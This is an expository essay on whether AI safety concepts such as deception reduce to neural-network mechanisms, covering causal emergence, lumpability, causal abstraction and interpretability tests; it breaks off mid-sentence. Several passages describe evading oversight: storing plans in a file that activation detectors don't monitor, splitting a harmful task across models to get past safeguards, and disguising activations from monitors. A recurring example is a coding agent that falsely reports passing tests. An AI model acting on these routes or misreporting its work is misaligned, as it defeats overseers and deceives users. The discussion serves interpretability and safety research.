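A grant proposal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, lists Matt Farr, Chris Pang and Sahil K as the authors of a draft paper that makes a different objection. Their project, MoSSAIC, criticises what they call the *causal-mechanistic paradigm*. This is the belief that researchers can break an AI system into smaller causal parts and then use those parts to build precise explanations of its behaviour. They think it depends on two assumptions:

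- *Fixity of structure*: as AI systems become more capable, their internal structure will stay stable enough for the techniques that researchers use to identify it to remain relevant.
- *Reliability of extrapolation*: researchers can use what they learn about this structure to make reliable claims about safety.

Both assumptions could fail, because a dangerous behaviour can survive a change of *substrate*, the programmable environment in which a system runs. Suppose researchers build detectors that find plans in a model's activations, and developers then give the model a file for writing its plans. The plans may now be in the file, which the detectors don't monitor. Attackers can also split a harmful task between several models. In a 2024 experiment, they gave the difficult but innocent parts of a job to a well-guarded model and the easy, harmful parts to a weaker one, and neither model's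 safeguards stopped them. MoSSAIC also cites evidence that attackers can disguise a model's activations from internal monitors while the model still produces harmful output.

This is multiple realisation again, and its consequences depend on the case, as Kim and Block's exchange showed. One test was Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, which is the standard design for language models. Researchers showed that Mamba's computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden version of the transformer's, and they could adapt their tools to it, though not reuse them unchanged. So a new architecture can require a new local reduction, which takes work but may be quite possible.

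Extrapolation is a problem for behavioural evidence too, since an agent that reports honestly with one set of tools may not do so with another. MoSSAIC's proposal, which is still speculative, is to keep concepts such as deception informal and have AI tools translate them into precise definitions for each type of system. It favours this over a theory abstract enough to fit every substrate, and illustrates the problem with such a theory using two methods for sorting a list, quicksort and mergesort. In theory both take a number of steps proportional to n log n for n items, but quicksort makes better use of a processor's fast memory, which the theory ignores.

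Their example of the file of plans is the hardest for mechanistic researchers to answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the field in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but accept that it explains only the *model*, meaning the network itself. An agent is a larger *system*, with tools, memory and sometimes other models. They concede that explaining the model may not be enough to explain what such a system does.

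### Systems with no shortcut

A further argument comes from *computational irreducibility*, the lack of any shortcut to a system's later states, which is close to Bedau's weak emergence. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without following every orbit, but ecologists have no comparable formula for a forest. If advanced AI agents are more like forests, the most efficient way to find out what one will do in some environment is to run it there, and studying its weights won't provide the answer any sooner. People who make this argument put more hope in coarse models. Ecologists can't predict which tree will fill a particular gap in the canopy, but they can predict roughly which species will make up the forest.

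Nobody has shown that AI agents are irreducible in this sense. Even if they are, that is no reason to prefer concepts like deception to mechanistic ones, because if there is no shortcut to predicting what an agent will do, the concept of deception can't provide one either. If "this agent hides failed tests" does predict what the agent will do, then there is a shortcut to predicting that behaviour, and a description of the agent's circuits might also provide one.

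Irreducibility also mainly limits exact prediction. We have to run the R pentomino to find out what debris it leaves, but we know from the rules of the Game of Life that it can't spread by more than one cell per step in any direction. Safety researchers would most like to have a guarantee of that kind, derived from the lowest level, for an AI system. They can also use a model's internals without predicting far ahead, for example by reading its activations while it runs or by tracing the cause of a failure afterwards.

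### Facts outside the network

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the standard philosophical view, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to form a false belief. Lying means telling someone something you don't believe. A person can deceive without lying by leaving something out, and can lie without deceiving anyone if nobody believes the lie.

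Suppose the coding agent writes that all tests pass when one has failed. One programmer believes it, but another has the test results open and doesn't. The agent's activations could be identical in the two cases, but it has deceived only the first programmer. Successful deception, like the falsehood of a report, depends on the agent's surroundings, so a description of the network alone can't define it, however good interpretability tools become.

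This is the most secure argument for the view that some safety concepts don't reduce to weights and activations. But it doesn't depend on complexity, and would apply equally to a network with ten neurons. It also doesn't rule out reducing those concepts to the network, the user and the test results taken together.

Safety researchers often care more about whether a model tried to deceive than about whether it succeeded, and whether it tried depends more on what is inside the model. Williams and colleagues point out that it is highly controversial whether models have the beliefs and intentions that the standard definitions of deception require. We could avoid this problem by calling a model deceptive whenever it persistently misleads people, whatever its internal states. But the hope of detecting deception from a model's internals depends on a definition that includes beliefs and intentions.

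Outside facts also determine which concealment is harmful. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from people who report chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. All three conceal information the model has, but developers should want to remove only the first.

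*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions about deception using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, what procedure it uses and what physically carries out the procedure. A cash register, for example, adds, may do so in decimal or binary, and may use gears or a chip. For deception, the first level covers what purpose it serves and what counts as deceiving. The second covers how the model represents the truth and the intention to hide it, and the third covers which parts of the network carry out the deception. The paper finds that most research had focused on the third level, and that the question of what counts as deception was relatively neglected.

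### Explanations already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that there is a gap between the parts and the whole. They even call networks an example of "the pitfalls of reductionism", because researchers understand each part but not the system. They still expect mechanistic research to succeed, for this reason:

1. A network generalises, meaning that it does well on inputs it hasn't seen, by picking up regularities in its training data.
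2. A regularity makes a shorter description possible. A pendulum's equation and starting position can replace a long table of its later positions.
3. So a network that generalises contains structure that is more compact than the data, and this structure is an implicit explanation of its outputs.
4. Researchers can look for this explanation with unusual freedom, because they can observe and change every step of the computation and repeat any experiment exactly.

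They count an explanation as *faithful* only if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. If one pupil knows by heart that 6 × 7 is 42 and another adds up six sevens, an explanation that matched only their answers would fit both.

They also set three conditions, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. Suppose a direction in the coding agent's activations seems to mean "a test failed". Researchers must be able to tell from this direction whether a test failed. If they erase it, the agent must get worse at tasks that depend on knowing whether a test failed. If they insert it into a run in which every test passed, the agent must become more likely to act as if one had failed.

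The third step of their argument is the weak point. A structure can be compact compared with the training data and still be far too long for a person to follow, or it can consist of thousands of small, unrelated regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that success depends on a conjecture they call *explanatory optimism*. Its strong form is that humans, given enough time and good tools, could understand everything important to the behaviour of such systems, and its weak form is that they could understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on *alien concepts*, which matter to the computation but which no human could grasp. They offer no argument for the conjecture and invite others to prove or refute it.

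Kästner and Crook are more confident, because scientists have often had to invent concepts for unfamiliar things. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) gives a reason for doubt, arguing that networks succeeded where earlier AI failed because programmers didn't have to list the relevant concepts in advance, and that mechanistic interpretability tries to undo this. But an explanation doesn't have to perform the network's task, just as a chess commentator can explain why a move was strong without being able to find such moves.

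Full access alone is not enough to understand a system, as the microprocessor example showed. Kästner and Crook point out that researchers also know a network's architecture, training data and objective, and that they can choose to develop models that are easier to study, which neuroscientists can't do with brains.

### Mechanisms at more than one level

Kästner and Crook's main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and his colleagues generated images that strongly activated individual neurons, and found a family of neurons that seemed to detect curves. They confirmed this with photographs, and then with artificial curves in different colours to make sure the neurons weren't responding to particular curved objects. They traced the connections back to the input and found that early neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and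 slight curves, and even later ones combine those into full curves. They then set the weights of an artificial version of these neurons by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

The curve-detection circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its discoverers could describe how it works in a few sentences because many of its neurons do the same job at different angles. This is the best evidence in the debate that a large number of weights can have a short explanation. However, it covers only the first five layers of an image classifier, and curves are easier to define than concepts that matter for AI safety, such as lying.

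Williams and colleagues apply the mechanist account of biology, in which no level has priority, to neural networks. They conclude that researchers can reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists neurons, features, circuits and the activity of populations of neurons among the things mechanistic researchers study. Mechanistic interpretability in this broad sense includes representation engineering.

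The remaining disagreement is about where to start and how to divide the effort. Hendrycks and Hiscott have a good deal of support on where to start. He et al. repeat Marr's advice that to understand how birds fly, one should begin with aerodynamics, not the material of feathers. Williams et al. add that careful studies of behaviour, especially of when it breaks down, can suggest which mechanisms to look for.

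### Variables that screen off the weights

Showing that a higher level has explanatory autonomy takes more than showing that a system has many parts. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) say that we have to identify coarse-grained variables that predict a model's behaviour and screen off its weights and activations. The study of fluids meets this standard, since engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from quantities such as its pressure, without tracking its molecules.

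They warn that trained networks differ from fluids. Water's flow results from interactions between simple, near-identical molecules. This is an example of what they call *knowledge-out* emergence, in which complex behaviour comes out of simple parts. Organisms, economies and language models are *knowledge-in* systems, which take in large amounts of structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts every weight individually, so swapping two weights may change what the network computes, while swapping two water molecules doesn't change the flow. We therefore can't assume that the details of a network average out as they do in a fluid.

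Knowledge-in systems can still have good higher-level descriptions. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds, in which each bird follows a few local rules and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. They also regard our everyday psychology of beliefs and desires as a successful theory of human beings that screens off most of neuroscience. But they don't think anyone can establish the equivalent for a language model from its behaviour alone, because researchers also have to find out what the behaviour corresponds to inside the network. If they are right, showing that "deception" is an autonomous concept for models requires the research into their internals that the concept was supposed to replace.

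### Sudden abilities

Machine-learning researchers often use "emergence" in a different sense. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. McKenzie notes that they cited Anderson's *More Is Different* for the idea that quantitative changes can produce qualitative ones. In a standard example, which Krakauer and colleagues repeat, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

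In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. An addition counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a four-digit answer right with probability

p⁴.

On these simplified assumptions, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to values of p of about 32%, 53% and 95%. Accuracy on single digits improves steadily, but the score for whole answers rises sharply because every digit must be right. The models are also unevenly spaced in size: the second is about twice as large as the first, and the third is 13 times as large as the second.

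*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which jumps remained even with continuous scores. Some researchers find that a model stays at chance on a difficult task until its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls below a threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a further reply, that even a smooth improvement can matter a great deal if it lifts a model above a meaningful baseline.

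It doesn't matter for reduction who is right, because whether an ability appears suddenly and whether we can derive it from the parts are separate questions. The same review describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. The change coincided with the formation of *induction heads*, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. So this ability appears suddenly, and researchers have a mechanistic explanation of it. Krakauer and colleagues point out that ordinary software may also fail completely until somebody writes its last missing piece, but we don't call the finished program emergent.

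Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models matter for safety, because a developer who tests only small models may be unprepared for them. This forecasting problem would exist even if researchers could explain every ability after it appeared.

### Laws for whole networks

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of neural networks, which they call *learning mechanics*, is already taking shape. The theory describes how training changes a network and, like the physics of gases, deals mostly with aggregate quantities.

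One of their examples concerns the curvature of the loss. Training moves the weights downhill on a landscape whose height is the loss. Near the bottom of a valley, the height in one direction is roughly ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. Each training step of size η changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

In experiments with full-batch training, in which every step uses all the data, the largest curvature of the loss (λ) often rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it, where η is the learning rate. When λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and ends up further away than before, but this overshooting tends to push the weights towards flatter regions. The largest curvature therefore follows a simple law, although training adjusts each weight individually.

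This shows that networks can have useful coarse-grained variables. But safety researchers most want other variables, since they can't tell from curvature or average loss whether a model will lie about a test. Simon and colleagues accept this, and expect that researchers will need learning mechanics, which they compare to physics, mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals, which they compare to psychology. They also aim to predict average behaviour accurately, whereas a safety failure may be a rare exception.

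### How far the comparison holds

Neural networks resemble chemistry in some respects and biology in others, but researchers have complete access to them, which makes a reduction easier to look for than in either science. A successful reduction may not last as long, however, because a circuit diagram of this year's model may not fit its successor, whereas the mass of the electron does not change. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks with different designs often learn similar representations, which would let researchers apply findings from one model to another. They also cite work from 2026 showing that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

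| | Chemistry | Biology | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the parts | Known equations, which chemists can solve accurately only for small molecules | Partial, since biologists can't record everything in a living cell | Complete: researchers can read and change every weight and activation, and repeat any run |
| Uniformity of the parts | All electrons are identical, as are all nuclei of the same isotope in the same state | Cells and molecules of one type are similar, but vary with the organism and its history | The operations are uniform, but training sets each weight individually |
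| Selection history | None for molecules in general | Natural selection, which biologists have to reconstruct | Training, which developers choose and can record |
| Stability of the lower level | The same particles and laws everywhere | The chemistry is fixed, but genes and mechanisms evolve | The arithmetic is fixed, but weights change with each training run and architectures change within years |

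## Mathematical tests of whether a higher-level description stands on its own

Krakauer and colleagues want higher-level variables that screen off a network's weights. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed several exact tests of whether a variable does this. The tests sometimes give different results for the same system, and a system with four states is enough to show why.

### When states can share a group

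A *Markov chain* is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state. Suppose a chain has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it is equally likely to go next to 1, 2 or 3, and once in state 4, it never leaves. These could be the internal states of a very simple coding agent that reports its test results honestly in the first three states and falsely in the fourth.

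Put states 1, 2 and 3 in a group called A, and state 4 in a group of its own called B. The chain is *lumpable* into these groups if all the members of a group have the same chance of moving to each other group. In symbols, for any two states i and j in the same group and any other group G,

P(i → G) = P(j → G),

where P(i → G) is the sum of the probabilities of moving from i to each state in G.

States 1, 2 and 3 all have zero chance of moving to B, so the grouping works. The higher level has its own law, which is that A stays A and B stays B. The group also screens off the details, so if we know that the agent is in A, learning that it is in state 2 doesn't help us predict whether its next report will be honest.

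If state 3 instead moves to state 4 half the time, and otherwise to 1, 2 or 3 with equal chances, the chance of moving to B is 1/2 from state 3 but still zero from states 1 and 2, so the chain is no longer lumpable into A and B.

This failure can be hard to notice. If the agent starts in state 1, 2 or 3 at random, its chance of moving to B is 1/6 at every step for as long as it remains in A. An auditor who saw only the reports would find a steady rule that an honest agent turns dishonest one time in six. But someone who could read the internal state would make better predictions, and an attacker who could put the agent in state 3 would succeed half the time. The 1/6 is an average over different risks, like the average risk for smokers in Sober's cigarette example.

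When a grouping is lumpable, we get the higher-level law by adding up lower-level probabilities. The bridge law is "the system is in A if and only if it is in state 1 or 2 or 3", which is the sort of list that Fodor said could not appear in a law. The list is acceptable here because its members behave alike in the relevant respect. A lumpable level therefore has explanatory autonomy even though it reduces to the level below. We can also predict the group's behaviour without simulating the individual states, so that behaviour isn't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

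The details may still matter for other predictions. Suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 follow a fixed cycle, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, while state 4 again stays put. The same grouping works, but someone who knows only that the system is in A can't predict the next state. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in a grouping. The grouping may fail to reproduce the lower level's behaviour in summary, or the group may be a poor substitute for the states it summarises. For the cycle, the first error is zero and the second is large.

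### Effective information

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) claimed in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* that a higher level can have stronger causal relationships than the level below. They measured the strength of these relationships with *effective information*. To calculate it, we set the system to each of its states equally often, let it take one step, and work out how much information its next state gives about the state we chose.

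The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, our uncertainty is

H = the sum of p × log₂(1/p).

Two equally likely outcomes give 1 bit of uncertainty, and four give 2 bits. Effective information is the uncertainty about the next state minus the average uncertainty that remains once we know which state we set.

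For the original chain the calculation goes as follows.

- **Lower level.** We set each of the four states a quarter of the time. The next state is then equally likely to be any of the four, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. If we know that we set state 4, no uncertainty remains. If we know that we set 1, 2 or 3, three outcomes are equally likely, which leaves log₂3, or 1.585 bits. The average is ¾ × 1.585 = 1.189, so the effective information is 2 − 1.189 = 0.81 bits.
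- **Higher level.** We set A half the time and B half the time. The next group is uncertain by 1 bit, and knowing which group we set removes all of that uncertainty. The effective information is 1 bit.

The higher level has more effective information, which Hoel and his colleagues call *causal emergence*. The gap can be much larger. If a thousand states mix at random among themselves and one other state stays put, effective information is about 0.01 bits at the lower level and still 1 bit at the higher one.

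*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) uses the same four-state chain to compare higher levels with error-correcting codes. A sender chooses a state, and a receiver reads the next one. Four states could carry 2 bits per step, but the receiver can't tell whether the sender chose 1, 2 or 3, so much of the message arrives garbled. Using only the two groups halves the rate to 1 bit per step, but every bit arrives correctly.

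The effect can also occur without randomness. Hoel describes a deterministic network of six logic gates that has 2.43 bits of effective information at the lower level and 3 bits at the higher level. Many of its lower-level states lead to the same next state, so the next state is a poor guide to the one before. The result also depends on how the parts are grouped. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) groups the four parts of another network in two ways. One raises effective information from 1.15 bits to 1.55, and the other lowers it to 0.18.

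### Where the extra information comes from

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* that the gain is only a "normalization issue". The two calculations use different interventions. If we put the system in each of its four states a quarter of the time, it is in group A three-quarters of the time, but the higher-level calculation puts it in A only half the time.

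We can make the interventions match by setting state 4 half the time and each of the other states a sixth of the time. At the lower level, the next state is then 4 with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6, which gives an uncertainty of 1.79 bits. Once we know which state we set, the remaining uncertainty is 1.585 bits half the time and zero the other half, or 0.79 bits on average. The difference is exactly 1 bit, the same as at the higher level. If we instead set A three-quarters of the time, the higher-level figure falls to 0.81 bits. The whole gain in this chain therefore comes from the choice of interventions.

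Aaronson's point holds in general: when the interventions at the two levels match, the lower-level description gives at least as much information about the system's future as the higher-level one, because anyone who knows the system's exact state can work out which group that state belongs to. This agrees with Sober's proof that the complete physical facts screen off the higher-level ones.

Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that matching the interventions leads to absurd results. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of ways the atoms in the switch can realise each position. Experimenters instead flip the switch both ways equally often. This is a good reason to choose higher-level interventions when studying a higher-level cause. But it doesn't show that the lower-level description leaves anything out, and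 Hoel accepts in the same reply that the lower level fixes everything about the higher one.

A higher-level intervention can also be ambiguous. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) criticize Hoel's account for this in *Causal Emergence* and attribute the problem partly to its use of averages. In the altered chain, "set the system to A" could mean setting it to state 1, from which a false report can't come next, or to state 3, from which one comes half the time. Averaging gives 1/6, which is wrong for all three states. The essay *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* gives the medical example of total cholesterol. Studies of whether raising it causes heart disease may disagree because it combines LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects, and "raise cholesterol" doesn't specify which to raise.

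Effective information and lumpability can also lead to different conclusions, as four versions of the chain show. In the last two versions, state 3 otherwise moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability.

| Version of the chain | Lumpable into A and B? | Effective information below | Effective information above |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 1, 2 and 3 mix at random | Yes | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| States 1, 2 and 3 follow a fixed cycle | Yes | 2 bits | 1 bit |
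| State 3 moves to 4 half the time | No | 0.70 bits | 0.65 bits |
| State 3 moves to 4 one time in ten | No | 0.73 bits | 0.89 bits |

The last version is the troubling one for safety because effective information is higher for the groups, even though they don't show that state 3 is the only route to a false report. A measure of average causal strength can give a higher score to a description that leaves out a rare failure.

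### Hoel's revision

In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) concedes that a theory of causal emergence shouldn't depend on setting every state equally often. He also now discards groupings that are inconsistent with the behaviour of the level below.

His new measure combines two quantities. *Determinism* is high if a state leaves little doubt about what comes next, and *specificity* is high if different states have different effects. For n states,

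determinism = 1 − (average uncertainty once we know the state we set) / log₂n,

specificity = (uncertainty about the next state) / log₂n.

Hoel adds the two and subtracts 1. The result equals the information in bits divided by log₂n, the most that n states could carry. The original chain scores 0.41, since it carries 0.81 bits out of a possible 2. Merging only states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.58, and adding state 3 to the group raises it to 1. Hoel credits each step with its own gain instead of picking a single best level, so a system can work at several levels at once.

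The revised measure partly survives Aaronson's objection. If we set state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, both levels carry 1 bit, but the lower level scores 0.5 and the higher level still scores 1. The lower level could have carried 2 bits, but distinctions between states 1, 2 and 3 that make no difference to what happens next take up half of that capacity. This difference between the levels is real and a good reason to stop tracking those distinctions, but the lower-level description still contains all the information in the higher-level one.

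Hoel says that causal emergence can occur in fully reducible levels. He maintains that the gains are irreducible, but in these examples we also calculate the gains from the lower-level probabilities. Like Putnam's peg, his theory therefore supports only the most modest sense of irreducibility.

Finding the best grouping is also difficult. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, but 20 states in about 52 trillion. Hoel suggests using his method to study neural networks, but researchers could not try every grouping of a network's activations, so they would need approximations or some prior idea of which groups to test. Jonas and Kording had the same problem with their microprocessor.

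### Closure, or what software has

Fernando Rosas and colleagues took a different approach in *Software in the natural world* (2024). Someone who knows a spreadsheet's formulas can predict what it will display without measuring any voltages. Rosas and colleagues set out to define what makes this possible and to find other systems whose levels work the same way.

Each level has a smallest possible machine for predicting its future. Each state of this machine is a group of all the possible histories of the level that lead to the same forecast. A higher level is *computationally closed* if we can get its machine by merging states of the lower level's machine.

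In the chain whose first three states follow a cycle, the lower-level machine needs all four states, because each leads to a different future. Merging 1, 2 and 3 gives the machine for A and B, which needs only two states. In the original chain, states 1, 2 and 3 lead to identical forecasts, so the smallest lower-level machine already treats them as one state. A researcher who had never thought of group A would find it by looking for the smallest machine that predicts the individual states.

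*Informational closure* is a related condition and another version of screening off. A higher level has it if, once we know that level's past, the lower level's past adds nothing to our prediction of the higher level's future. A level that meets this condition is also computationally closed. If two lower-level histories lead to the same forecast for every detail, they must lead to the same forecast for the groups, so they belong to the same state of the higher-level machine. The altered chain doesn't have informational closure, because knowing that the agent is in state 3 changes our prediction of its next report.

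Closure explains how a program can be a proper subject of study although it is nothing over and above the hardware. The program stops being a proper subject when its level is no longer closed, as when vibration causes errors in Block's example.

Hoel objects that closure shows only that a higher-level description is accurate, not that it contributes anything causally. The cycle supports his distinction, since its groups are closed but bring no gain on his measure. But closure is usually the more important property for safety. Someone relying on the concept of honesty needs to know whether an agent's internal details would change the prediction, and a high average score doesn't show that.

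### Interventions that give the same result at both levels

Lumpability and closure describe a system that runs undisturbed, but safety researchers also want to know what will happen if they change it. *Causal abstraction* also covers such interventions. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined it in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it for neural networks.

Suppose we have a detailed causal model of a system, a simpler one, and a map τ that turns each detailed state into a simple one. Each intervention i on the detailed model must have a counterpart i′ on the simple one. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if

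τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of i′ in the simple model.

In other words, we get the same answer whether we intervene on the lower-level system and then summarise the result, or summarise first and then intervene on the higher-level description. This extends Carroll and Parola's condition from the passage of time to interventions.

For a chain, the test compares probabilities. Setting state 1 and setting state 3 both correspond to "set A". In the original chain they also have the same result, because the system stays in A. In the altered chain their results differ, so no single rule for "set A" can give the correct probabilities for both.

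The definition doesn't require the simple model to be much simpler than the detailed one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, although not a useful one. Causal abstraction can therefore establish that a higher-level account is correct, but we have to decide separately whether it is useful.

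### Testing a network by swapping

Researchers use *interchange interventions* to find out whether a network uses a particular algorithm. The school method for adding two-digit numbers, for example, is to add the ones, carry a 1 if they come to more than 9, and then add the tens. We want to know whether a language model has an internal variable that works like the carry.

1. Run the model on "27 + 64". The answer is 91, and the carry is 1.
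2. Run it on "18 + 11". The answer is 29, and the carry is 0. Record the activations that we think represent the carry.
3. Run the model on "27 + 64" again, but replace those activations with the recorded ones and let it finish.
4. Compare its answer with the algorithm's. If we change the carry from 1 to 0 in the school method and leave everything else alone, we get 81.

If the model also answers 81, this pair of sums supports the hypothesis. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs and report the share that match, which they call the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The test is stricter than checking whether the model adds correctly, because a model that had memorised every sum would also answer 91 but might have no carry to swap.

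The carry might be spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search* to handle this case. It learns new coordinates for the activations, usually by rotating the old ones, so that changing one or a few of the new coordinates has the effect of changing the carry. The method assumes that the model represents the carry along straight directions.

A successful test would reduce the carry to activations. The new coordinates supply the bridge law, and the swaps show that the variable has the carry's role in the calculation. As with molecular structure, researchers needed the concept of a carry before they could look for one in the activations.

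The result of a causal abstraction test applies only to the inputs tested. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama model does arithmetic with cyclic concepts, defines causal abstraction over a particular set of input pairs.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

The coordinates don't have to be straight directions. If a network represents the carry in a more complicated way, a more flexible mapping might find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the mapping, this flexibility makes the test useless. Almost any network then matches any algorithm for the task, on five assumptions:

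- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Every input produces its own pattern of activations, so a complicated enough mapping can treat the pattern as a label for the input. It can look up what the carry should be for that input and store that value in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reverse mapping can look up a pattern of activations that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The network then contributes little more than a distinct pattern for each input and a way of producing each answer.

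Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. They used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but flexible mappings could align the algorithm with models of every size. These mappings reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

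In a smaller network trained to compare pairs of inputs, a flexible mapping matched two algorithms almost perfectly at every layer, but scored only about 50% on a third algorithm that copied the first input. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mapping wasn't powerful enough. They also say that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, and they describe the one in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, so it isn't guaranteed to work on new inputs.

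The complexity of the mapping is still informative. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, whereas the most complicated ones did so from the start, so training had made the algorithm much easier to find. Carroll and Parola similarly distinguish emergence through a simple map from emergence through a complicated one. Anyone claiming that a network implements an algorithm should therefore report how flexible the mapping was and how well the same method does on an untrained network.

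This result limits what either side of the debate about reduction can conclude. Someone who finds "deception" in a model's activations with a very flexible mapping has not reduced it to anything, because the same method might find it in a network with random weights. But failing to find a concept with simple mappings doesn't show that it is irreducible, since the model may represent it in a more complicated way. Even a good match may not be the only one, as researchers have found competing explanations of the same small networks.

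### False matches with simple mappings

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by the same researcher, shows that allowing only linear mappings doesn't fully solve the problem. It tested whether such a mapping could find a variable that a model almost certainly doesn't use.

English verbs agree with their subjects in number but not in gender. Suppose a model has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and we add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but connects to nothing afterwards, so it doesn't affect the model's behaviour. A mapping can still combine the two directions into one coordinate. If we then swap in that coordinate's value from a sentence about a woman, the difference in gender pushes the activations along the direction for number, and the verb becomes plural, as if the model had a rule that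 women take plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues call this kind of false match a *parasite feature* and prove that one exists whenever the two directions separate their cases clearly enough.

They found this false rule in a real Pythia model without adding an artificial neuron, using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. More worryingly, they found a parasite feature for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Researchers had proposed the carry as a plausible part of how the model adds. Rotations alone had failed to find it, but the swaps worked with the more flexible mapping.

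Closer inspection showed that the mapping had combined two perpendicular directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one and another that changes the answer by 10. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects lined up with the one that changed the verb. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two suspicious dimensions from Llama, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore seems to make little use of the suspicious dimensions, although other parts of it may have compensated for their loss.

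This shows that high accuracy on swaps is not enough to establish that Llama has a carry, though it may still have one. Neuroscientists have had similar trouble interpreting interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes a brain region in zebra finches where brief silencing impairs singing at once, but birds with permanent damage there recover. An intervention can change behaviour without revealing what the part normally does. For networks, it helps to add Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that erasing a variable must impair the task, and to check that the effect holds for new inputs.

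### Why these tests can't show strong emergence

All of these tests start with a map that assigns every lower-level state to exactly one higher-level state. The lower level therefore fixes the higher one, and researchers can derive the higher-level behaviour by running the system and applying the map. The tests show whether we can ignore lower-level details, or whether a proposed higher-level account is correct, but they assume that there is no strong emergence.

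Carroll and Parola describe a stronger kind, which they call *augmented emergence*, in which the higher level has features that the lower level lacks entirely, so one lower-level state may correspond to several higher-level states. In the four-state chain, for example, the agent in state 2 could be either sincere or scheming, and this would affect its next report even though the complete list of states and probabilities was the same in both cases. To find something similar in a neural network, researchers would have to run it twice with the same weights, inputs, surroundings and random numbers, and get different behaviour that no hardware fault could explain.

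## Experiments on small networks whose computation can be worked out

Reduction is most likely to succeed with small networks trained on simple tasks. Researchers can often test such a network on every possible input and compare its answers with the correct ones. If nobody could derive such a network's behaviour from its weights, there would be little hope of doing so for a large language model.

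The most studied task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because dividing 13 by 12 leaves 1.

### How one network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network's one layer consists of an attention step, which combines information from the two numbers, and 512 neurons.

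They found that the network adds by turning numbers into angles:

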